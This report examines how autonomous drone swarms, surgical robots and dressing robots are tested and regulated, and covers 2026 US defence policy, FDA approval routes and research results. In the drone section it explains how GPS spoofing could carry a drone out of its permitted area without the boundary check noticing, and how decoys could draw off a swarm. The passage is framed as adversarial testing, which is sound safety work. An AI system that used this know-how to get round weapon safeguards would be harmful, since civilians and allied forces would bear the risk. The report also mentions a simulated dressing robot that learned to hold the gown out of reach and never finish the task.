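Spoofing means sending false satellite-navigation signals. If the false position drifts by 1 metre per second, then after ten minutes a drone will be 600 metres from where its software places it. It could leave the permitted square and still pass its boundary check, because the check uses the same false position. A check that does not rely on satellite navigation, such as comparing camera images with a map, could catch the error. Testers would have to try faster and slower drifts to find the largest error that goes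 undetected.

Decoys can exploit the reassignment rule. If the software sends another drone whenever a vehicle still looks intact after a hit, a steel dummy that keeps its shape could absorb the whole swarm. A limit on the number of drones per target would prevent this, but an enemy who discovered the limit would build sturdier vehicles or more dummies. The testers who play the enemy count as adaptive only if they see how the swarm behaved in one trial and change their methods before the next.

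There are 1,140 ways to lose three drones out of 20. If the losses can occur in any of 30 minutes, there are 34,200 cases, and a simulator could run each one many times. Covering every case becomes impossible once links between drones can fail separately, because the 17 remaining drones form 136 pairs and the link between each pair may work or not. Live trials can cover only a small sample of these cases.

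The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Its standard is "sufficient confidence", and it makes the under secretary for research responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Two reviewers acting in good faith could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same results.

### Changes and records

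After the initial operational tests, any change to the system must be suitably tested to check that it has not weakened the critical safety features. Each new or revised "operating state" also needs its own tests, as set by the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. In the example, the states might be search, approach, attack, out of contact and return. An update that lets a drone go from "out of contact" to "attack" changes which states can follow one another, and that may require new operational tests of the whole system even though the update adds no state.

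Retraining is harder to classify. It changes the weights, and therefore the choices a drone makes in each state, but not the states themselves. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from those already approved, but the directive does not define how large a difference that is. Before fielding, officials must also verify that the developer can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. A team that can retrain in a day but needs a month to retest will be tempted to shorten the tests.

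Investigators of a mistaken attack would need each drone's software version, its estimated position, the images it used, and the times it sent and received messages. They would also need the bids or scores behind each assignment. An attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it hits the target, so it would have to send its records to other drones or to the ground beforehand, and jamming may block the transmission. Designers could have each drone store a short summary of its neighbours' records, and testers could check whether the surviving drones hold enough to reconstruct the decision.

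### The rewriting of the rules in 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. The accompanying *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2026) states that fielded systems should be robust, steerable and controllable, but that aim does not set a standard for tests.

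The 90 days ended on 3 September. That autumn's reports on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons do not mention a new directive, so the department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. The 2023 directive remains the best public guide to the testing rules.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang, the draft would put the existing review process into law. It would also require ways for an operator to intervene and records of the data and logic behind target selection, and it would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

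Near misses matter because attacks on the wrong target should be rare. If drones pick the wrong vehicle a hundred times and operators stop 99 of those attacks, a repository of accidents alone would contain one case. Near misses are harder to count in a swarm, because the software may correct a bad assignment before any person sees it. Nobody will report such a correction unless the rules define it as a near miss.

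The committee based much of its text on a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill repeats most of the directive's testing rules, but it differs from the directive in other ways:

- An approval lasts three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant". If a developer retrained a swarm every week, that period would see about 156 versions.
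- The exemption for defence against mass attacks no longer requires a base or vehicle with people in it.
- A weapon without continuous human monitoring can be exempt if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.
- The bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines these by the danger if the weapon fails. It does not specify how much judgement each level requires.

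The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is less specific and directs the Pentagon to update its policy, taking many of the same issues into account. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the final act among the business Congress had to complete. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also describes negotiations as under way. It was therefore still undecided whether the final act would include the repository.

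### Fewer testers and a new command

The Senate draft would require the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that autonomous weapons work against adaptive opponents. The office reviews test plans and results independently of the people who run the weapons programmes. In its budget request for the same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

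A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that monitoring is already weak. The GAO questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials on four said that their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so these answers do not show how common such problems are in swarm projects. The division that teaches those principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

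The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous systems faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee by 7 January 2027 and initial operation by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the defence act looks weak.

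The Senate draft would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would know how units use the drones and could repeat a trial soon after an enemy changed its jamming. But they would also answer to a commander whose success depends on fielding those drones. An independent office with enough staff to check their results would reduce that conflict of interest, so the proposed cut matters more.

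Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems grow and which end. They added that nobody would declare the new systems "ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test and reveals countermeasures that would not appear on a test range. But units can count the vehicles they destroy more easily than the civilians they hit by mistake, especially behind enemy lines. A competition scored only on destroyed vehicles would favour the swarm that attacks on weaker evidence.

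### What delay costs

Hegseth argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. An army without enough drones, or without defences against them, will lose soldiers whom a faster purchase could have saved. If a base suffers one attack a month and waits a year for a defence that would stop half of them, it takes about six avoidable hits, and accident reports will not attribute the resulting deaths to time spent on testing.

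Slow tests can also produce poor evidence. If the enemy changes its jamming every two months, a year-long test programme produces results that are about six versions out of date. A force that tests briefly, fields a few drones and corrects them may end up with a safer weapon than one that tests an old design thoroughly. Speed also helps deterrence, since an opponent will not fear drones that are still under review.

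Hegseth applied this reasoning to drone defences in a memo of 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of use. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed.

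### What a wrong attack costs

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth on 12 June about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. He said the people at risk were US troops, allies and partners, and asked what would offset any shortening of the tests (Gallego, 2026). Among other questions, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the department had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit an incident so that host countries would withdraw basing or overflight rights. One such withdrawal could reduce US military power more than a late delivery of drones would.

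Common-cause failures are especially dangerous in a swarm. If each drone has a one in a thousand chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, 100 missions with 20 drones will produce two wrong attacks on average. When the errors are independent, they will usually occur one at a time. But if all the drones run the same network and it misclassifies an ally's trucks after they are repainted, the average may be the same, but 20 wrong attacks will occur on a single mission. Civilians on the ground have not accepted this risk and cannot report a defect to the developer.

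The argument for fielding these systems quickly is most convincing for the defence of a staffed base, where the targets are incoming drones, an operator can stop the system, and delay clearly puts people at risk. Even there, an interceptor could hit a friendly aircraft. The argument is much weaker for a swarm that searches a populated area for vehicles, because the benefit of early use is harder to measure and a mistake can kill many people. The 2023 directive already treats these cases differently. Faster tests would reduce the conflict between speed and testing in both cases, for example with a permanent test range, automatic checks of every software version, and first use in areas without civilians.

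### The British rules and Article 36

The United Kingdom's closest counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers defence AI in general, from planning through testing to use. The ministry appoints Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee this work in its main branches. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, but it names the officials who must approve particular kinds. For the swarm of 20, JSP 936 would apply to the program that produced the target list, even if nobody called the program a weapon.

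British policy since 2022 has ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, this leaves the amount of involvement to be decided case by case. Both policies are internal, so either government can change its own without a legislative vote. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a military swarm.

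Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A ministry cannot waive this duty. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

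Article 36 does not prescribe a method or deadline for the review, or require the result to be published, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough a review was. Lawyers reviewing a swarm depend on engineers' tests to learn how often the drones mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, in what surroundings, and whether the error rate rises when drones drop out or lose contact. If the tests covered only single drones, the lawyers have little basis for an opinion on 20 drones that reassign targets among themselves.

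Hegseth's counter-drone memo allows about 10 days for a legal review once the lawyers have the required information. That may be enough if the information includes good test results. The Coons–Reed bill would let the under secretary for research temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. Developers are also most likely to retrain a swarm every few days during a conflict. Article 36 does not specify how much a control policy must change before it becomes a new weapon.

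## Surgical robots: coordinated instruments and medical-device approval

A company that wants to sell a surgical robot in the United States must first satisfy an outside regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas armed forces review their own weapons. No surgical robot on the US market appears to use learned multi-agent control. Researchers have trained two surgical instruments as separate agents, but only in simulation. Robots controlled by a single learned policy operated on pig organs in 2025 and on live rabbits in 2026.

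### How much cleared robots do by themselves

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) found 49 surgical robots in FDA records from January 2015 to December 2023 and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, still relies on their percentages.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical test data |
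|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed task | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan under supervision | 3 | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Does a whole procedure with little human involvement | 0 | – |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without people | 0 | – |

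The three Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, guide needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. In each case a surgeon reviews the plan. Bone keeps its shape, so a plan based on a scan stays accurate, whereas a gallbladder changes shape when an instrument pulls on it. Researchers in soft-tissue surgery are therefore interested in learned control, which can react to the current camera image.

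The FDA submissions for only two of the 49 robots included machine learning. In those two, it helped align the robot with the patient, move the camera and measure distances. The makers of three others advertised machine learning that their FDA summaries do not mention. In July 2025 Axel Krieger, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, said the FDA had recently approved a camera that follows an operation by itself, though the surgeon still controls the tools (Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025)).

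The autonomy levels are less precise than they look. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission instead describes systems by who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. This description is more useful for a learned system, because a surgeon may give up some of these functions and keep others.

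### Two instruments as two agents

A surgeon at a robot's console operates two instruments at a time while the others stay still. *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2021) studies learned policies intended to move the idle instruments. In its simulated task, taken from gallbladder removal, a gripper lifts the gallbladder to uncover a target, and an electric hook must then come within 5 mm of the target. The attempt fails if it takes longer than about 33 seconds or if the gripper pulls so hard that it loses hold.

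The two agents are the gripper and the hook, and both policies receive the camera's images. Scheikl and colleagues chose separate policies because a surgeon may want to take over either instrument at any moment. If one policy controlled both instruments, a takeover would leave it controlling only one, a situation that had not occurred in training. Separate policies each treat the other instrument as part of the environment, so either can, in principle, work with a human controlling the other.

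Thirty times a second, each policy picks one of nine actions. It can turn or tilt its instrument by 1 degree, slide it by 1 mm, or leave it still. A single controller for both instruments would have to choose among 81 pairs of actions. Training took 7 million steps, about 65 hours of simulated time.

The agents had separate rewards. The gripper earned points for uncovering the target, the hook earned points for getting closer to it, and both lost points for collisions. In early trials with a shared reward, the agents failed to learn the task, presumably because the reward did not indicate which of each agent's own actions had helped. A single network shared by both agents also failed, because it learned to grip first and then never learned to use the hook well.

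| Gripper | Hook | Trials | Successes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | 500 | 99.8% | 5.3 s |
| Human | Agent | 3 teams, 10 each | All | 5.1–5.7 s |
| Agent | Human | 3 teams, 10 each | All | 7.3–10.1 s |
| Human | Another human | 2 teams, 10 each | All | 13.2–14.2 s |
| One expert surgeon | Same surgeon | 10 | All | 19.8 s |

The people used game controllers and had trouble judging depth on the screen, so the times do not show that the agents would be faster than a surgeon in an operating theatre. A fairer comparison would keep the same surgeon and change only the assistant. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* did this in 2026, pairing one surgeon with an autonomous assistant and with three grades of human assistant on artificial organs.

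The table also leaves out the human-agent teams' practice, which continued until they stopped improving and took one team 34 attempts. During practice, the hook agent sometimes could not recover when its human partner did something unexpected. The gripper agent handled this much better because it had trained alongside a hook that was clumsy for a long time, which exposed it to many kinds of behaviour. The hook agent made progress only once the gripper was competent, so it had little training with a bad partner. A surgeon who takes over in an emergency is likely to act in ways the hook agent has not encountered.

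Average collision counts can hide a serious event. In one team where a human controlled the hook, the hook touched the liver for an average of 7.8 steps per trial, with a standard deviation of 23.4. Over ten trials, the standard deviation is exactly three times the average when one trial has all the contact and the other nine have none. One trial therefore probably had 78 steps of contact, or 2.6 seconds, which could cause a bad burn if the hook were live.

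Scheikl and colleagues did not transfer the policies to a robot, and their simulation involved no cutting. Their reward also depends on information available only in a simulator, such as how many pieces of the modelled gallbladder block the view. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the transfer of policies from simulation to soft tissue as still unreliable, citing later work by Scheikl. According to the paper, another group has tested simulator-trained policies in a live animal, but for the simpler jobs of holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips.

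### SRT-H and eight pig gallbladders

Kim, Chen and colleagues avoided that gap in *SRT-H* (2025) by training on real tissue. The Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer learned from recordings of people operating a da Vinci robot on organs from dead pigs. The recordings came from 34 organs and lasted about 17 hours, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work.

The system has two levels. Every three seconds, a planning network uses the five latest camera images to describe the next step in words, such as placing a second clip on the left tube. It also decides whether the robot needs a correction and, if so, which one, such as moving the right arm to the right. A second network turns one of these instructions into about two seconds of motion. The two levels form one controller for both arms, so SRT-H, unlike Scheikl's system, is not multi-agent.

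The robot did one part of a gallbladder removal, a 17-step task in which it put three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cut each between the clips. It completed the task on all eight test organs without anyone intervening, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot was about 41% slower. Krieger, who took part in the project, said the team ran it slowly so that people could step in.

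The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. These corrections were essential because the planner predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time. If each of the 17 steps had depended on a single prediction, only about 60% of operations would have had every step right (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). To teach recovery, the researchers deliberately started some demonstrations from a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper, according to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). However, the robot can only correct reversible mistakes, such as a missed grasp, and cannot undo a cut through the wrong tube.

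Eight successful operations in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 31%, by the same calculation used for failure-free hours (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate below 1% would require 299 operations without a failure. Counting the roughly 48 successful corrections as separate tests gives the same limit, because a failure rate of up to about 6% per correction, with six corrections per operation, still allows failure in about 31% of operations.

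Even that limit applies only to dead organs from healthy pigs. These organs do not bleed or move with breathing, whereas patients who need the operation often have an inflamed gallbladder.

### Live animals in 2026

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes how the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot stitched bowel in four living pigs. But the robot used conventional planning software. It also followed markers that people had placed on the tissue, a limitation the roboticist Blake Hannaford noted in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*.

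Yee and colleagues fitted sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. A single policy trained on these recordings then controlled two robot arms and the electric current that divides the tissue in four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, selected each phase of the operation by keypress, and could take over at any time.

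The policy completed three of the four operations, each in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward position, and a conventional safety limit stopped the arm before the policy could move it. People finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits were well a week later. Three successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

The surgeon had to select the phase because the network meant to do so failed with the camera used in the live operations, agreeing with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six measurements taken at handover were outside the range in the demonstrations. Although the policy still worked in those operations, a product with stated operating conditions would need a rule about whether it may start when measurements are out of range.

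Yee and colleagues' most useful result for a regulator is that the networks that best predicted the surgeon's recorded movements were the least safe in simulation, where they had to act on the consequences of their own movements. Developers often choose among trained networks by this kind of prediction accuracy. As the team allowed training to change more of the image-processing network, the prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

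### What a US developer must show

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and puts all surgical robots in Class II, moderate risk. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows, mainly through non-clinical tests, that the robot is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of moderate-risk device can take the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses its risks directly. Of the 49 robots, 44 took the 510(k) route and five took De Novo.

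A robot that cuts soft tissue under a learned policy has no obvious equivalent on the market, so it would probably need De Novo review or premarket approval, the strictest route, which is used for Class III devices. Lee and colleagues report speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots would fall into Class III. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which each version of a device is equivalent to the last but the small changes add up to a very different machine. Krieger expects automated suction and tissue-holding to arrive before anything like a gallbladder operation. That order is sensible, but such a series of steps could lead to predicate creep.

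Makers usually support their applications with international standards that the FDA recognises. Three of them matter most here:

- **ISO 14971** covers risk management. The maker lists hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks, and keeps checking them after sale. Safer design comes before protective devices, and warnings come last. The standard does not say how much risk is acceptable, so the maker has to set and defend that limit.
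- **IEC 62304** covers the software life cycle: planning, requirements, design, testing, maintenance and control of changes. It is strictest for software whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone. To choose the category, the maker has to assume that the software will fail, and can count only safeguards outside it.
- **IEC 80601-2-77** covers the basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots. Essential performance means the functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. For Scheikl's gripper, this might include keeping hold of the gallbladder without tearing it.

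A policy that controls an electrified hook would fall into the strictest software category unless an independent device could make its errors harmless. Yee and colleagues built several checks of this general kind, which let current flow only if the policy requested it twice in a row, the jaw was closed and an operator's interlock allowed it. Engineers can test such checks thoroughly, but the requirement for a detailed design of each software unit is much harder to meet, as with the aviation software standards.

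ISO 14971 also requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and results from eight pig organs give a poor one. A better estimate would have to come from clinical evidence. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, but these included all three at Level 3. Before testing a high-risk robot on patients, a US developer needs the FDA's permission, called an investigational device exemption, and the approval of an ethics board. Krieger's team planned to operate on live pigs before designing a first study in people.

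The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft, as far as public records show. The agency published it in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It asks manufacturers to manage data, risks and the user interface throughout a product's life. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA lists the final version among its lower-priority planned guidance (the "B-list").

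### Updating a learned model after clearance

A change to a medical device that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application to the FDA. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in the original application and can then make them without a new one. The FDA finalised guidance on these plans in December 2024, including a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the current version, issued on 18 August 2025.

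A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a product based on SRT-H, the maker might ask to retrain the planner on more recordings of the same 17 steps. Using the robot to remove tumours would be a new purpose and require a new application.

Writing the protocol is the hard part. Suppose it requires every retrained version to complete 299 operations on fresh organs without a failure. A version that fails in 1% of operations would then pass only one time in twenty. But if a maker tried 14 such versions, there would be an even chance that at least one passed by luck. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each one. Yee's results show that cheaper tests on recorded data could select a more dangerous version.

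When two learned agents work together, updating one also changes the other's environment. The plan would therefore have to require new tests of the two agents together and of each agent with surgeons who behave unpredictably.

### Interpretable models or stronger validation

Doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether medical AI should have to be explainable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to explanations produced afterwards by a second program. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong and users cannot tell when. She thinks developers should instead build models whose reasoning people can follow, and argues that these are often just as accurate when the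 data has meaningful variables.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, share her distrust of after-the-fact explanations but draw a different conclusion. A heat map may show that a network relied on one part of an X-ray, but not what it found there, and a doctor will tend to assume that it found something sensible. They think explanations can help developers find faults, but for decisions about individual patients they would rather rely on rigorous validation, including tests at hospitals that supplied no training data. Alex John London made a related point in 2019, noting that doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective.

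Others think this gives up too much. Amann and colleagues argued in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020) that leaving out explanation threatens basic values of medicine, including informed consent. Validation is also weak evidence of how a system will perform on a patient unlike those in the tests, and that is when a doctor most needs a reason to distrust the machine. Rudin's proposal has a practical problem in surgery, where the input is video. Readable rules work well with a few variables, such as age and blood pressure, but it is far from clear that they could steer two instruments through soft tissue.

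SRT-H falls between these positions. Its motion network receives the written instructions as input, so they are not explanations after the fact. A surgeon who reads that the robot is about to clip the left tube can object that it should be the right one. But the instructions do not show why the planner chose that step, and the motion network may carry it out badly. Even when the instruction is correct, the clip applier could close around both tubes, a mistake the robot did make and then corrected.

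### Two seconds to take over

Suppose a surgeon needs two seconds to notice a mistake, decide what to do and take control. An instrument 5 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 10 mm per second would reach it in half a second. To leave the surgeon two seconds, it would have to slow to 2.5 mm per second. The controller in the rabbit operations allowed up to 50 mm per second. The policy applied current for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each animal, so a surgeon who took two seconds to stop a wrongly aimed current would be too late to prevent much of the burn.

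A surgeon can't use a heat map or a paragraph of reasons in those two seconds. A short statement of what the robot will do next can help, but only if it appears before the movement starts. Delaying every three-second planning cycle by two seconds would make the operation about two-thirds longer, so it makes more sense to delay only the irreversible steps. SRT-H already stops for a person to swap the clip applier for the cutter, and the surgeon could use that pause to check the clips without time pressure.

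A surgeon who takes over one instrument also needs to know what the other will do. If Scheikl's gripper agent let go as the surgeon took control of the hook, the gallbladder would drop back over the target. If it kept lifting, it might tear the tissue. The best default is probably to switch off the current and then hold the gripper still. The surgeon has to learn this default before the operation, since there is no time to read about it during a takeover.

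Developers can measure whether a display helps, as Ghassemi and colleagues would want. They could use the planted-error test suggested for drone operators, in simulated operations with and without the display. If the display raised the share of errors that surgeons stopped in time from 80% to 90%, a trial would need about 200 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some errors should come with a correct-looking instruction on the screen, because it could reassure surgeons and slow their reactions.

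## A robot that dresses a patient: the human partner and the safety argument

A patient being dressed by a robot is awake and has to help by holding out an arm, pushing a hand through the sleeve and bending the elbow at the right moment, whereas a patient in robotic surgery lies still under anaesthesia. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 US study in which 92% of people in nursing facilities or receiving care at home needed help with dressing.

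The robots described here are research prototypes, and most pull a single sleeve over one arm. Researchers have trained both the robot and the patient as learned agents, but only in simulation. In the trials with people, the robot is the only learned agent.

### Training the robot and the patient together

In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) simultaneously trained two neural networks, one to control a robot arm and one to control a simulated patient. Each network adjusts its agent's joints a hundred times a second. Both agents receive the same reward, which rises as the sleeve moves up the patient's arm and falls when the robot stretches the cloth or presses on the patient. Before deployment, the engineers discard the patient's network, and a real person replaces the simulated patient.

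The force penalty was hard to set. With a reward designed for people who dress themselves, the robot shoved the patient and stretched the garment against the neck. With a strong penalty from the start, it held the gown just out of reach and never dressed the patient. Training for success first and raising the penalty afterwards worked better. The share of attempts in which the force stayed below 50 N (the weight of about 5 kg) then rose from 9% to 95% for a fully capable patient, but only from 33% to 65% for one with weak muscles.

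With the capable partner, the robot succeeded in all 100 simulated attempts. Clegg and colleagues then tested the same policies with impairments added to the simulated patient. Involuntary arm movements made no difference, but success fell to 53% with weak muscles and 57% with a stiff elbow. Training with each impairment raised success to about 99% for weakness and at least 95% for stiff elbows.

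The robot may account for less of the problem than the low figures suggest, because the simulated patient had also learned to move in a capable body and was just as unprepared for the stiff elbow. A real patient who has lived with a stiff elbow for years knows how to get into a sleeve, though one who had a stroke last week may not.

Many later studies use *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), a simulator in which dressing is one of six care tasks. It can give the simulated person a tremor, weak joints or a reduced range of movement, but only one at a time, whereas a stroke can leave an arm both weak and stiff. Training the person and the robot together raised task success by 30.4% on average, but this gain is weak evidence of how well the robot would work with a person it had not trained with.

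Clegg and colleagues also tested a real robot, but it dressed another robot, which held its arm in a fixed pose. The dressing robot succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts, with forces of at most 8.35 N.

### Partners the robot has not met

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practising together first. The obvious way to prepare a robot for it is to train with many partners, but the choice of partners also matters. In *Assistax* (2025), another simulator for care robots, a robot trained with five simulated people did significantly worse with 625 others it had not trained with. The researchers had deliberately made the five alike by picking those with the strongest preference for speed. The gap shrank when they used more partners or picked them at random. A developer who trains a robot only with fit young volunteers risks the same result.

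Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that training with more varied partners often fails to give reliable results with unseen ones. Their method blocks off parts of the task in training so that the agent meets partners that behave badly. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, instead kept one partner and varied the task, and their agents worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. Neither paper tests its method on dressing.

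A robot can also try to infer what its partner is like. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot trained to predict a person's next movement and to base its own actions on what it has inferred about them. The robot can keep adjusting its network after it starts working with the person. These adjustments help with unfamiliar people but complicate approval, because each one changes the policy that the developers tested.

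In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), software infers a robot partner's physical limits by watching it carry an object with another agent. On a new task, the software and the partner perform almost as well together as if the software had been given the true limits. The method assumes that the partner's goals are known and that its limits come from a fixed list. In a hospital, a physiotherapist could measure the patient's shoulder and enter the result.

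### How plausible a movement makes the robot fail

Any dressing robot will fail if the patient moves strangely enough. It is more useful to know how ordinary a movement can be and still defeat it. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, measure this by training a simulated person to make the robot fail while still moving naturally. The person's policy maximises

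−R − λD,

where R is the reward that the robot and the person earn together, D measures how much the person's movements differ from a reference set, and λ sets the price of moving unnaturally. At λ = 0 the person may do anything. At a high λ the person has to stay close to the reference movements. The software repeats the search for many values of λ and plots how natural each movement is against how badly the robot does. The natural-adversarial frontier is the outer edge of these points. A robust robot has a small area under it, because only strange movements defeat it.

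The tests used a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm, a simpler task than dressing.

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with ordinary movements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Varied partners | 0.584 | 83% |
| Predicting the partner's movements | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, plus the failures that the search found | 0.473 | 100% |

The standard policy almost never failed with its training partner, but the search found many fairly natural movements that made it fail. The paper reports that both existing methods for improving robustness helped, but in its table prediction has a larger area than standard training. The best policy was trained on failures found by the same kind of search later used to score it, so it also needs to be tested another way.

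Eight novices then used two of the robots in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to make the robots fail. No one found worse failures than the search did at the same level of naturalness. The researcher could send one robot into an unstable rotation just by stretching out an arm. The two robots' training differed only in its random starting point, so evidence about one trained policy does not apply to another trained the same way.

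"Natural" here means similar to a simulated person. A frail patient's everyday tremor might count as unnatural, and the search would then exclude it. The network that scores naturalness also has no memory, so it can fail to detect unnatural timing.

### Trials with people

Hao and colleagues trained their policy in simulation on still arms, because simulators model cloth on a moving limb poorly. They then adjusted it with camera and force data from 192 real trials on eight people aged 21 to 29. In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate 210 demonstrations, which also used still arms. Their system has a separate component that tracks the bare skin just ahead of the sleeve and shifts the gripper as the arm moves.

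| | Hao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12, aged 21–39 | 9, ages not given |
| Trials of the new policy | 168 | 36 |
| Average share of the arm covered | 85% | 88% |
| Hardest movement | Lowering the arm: 60% | Taking an object: 50% |
| Force threshold | 18 N | 120 N |

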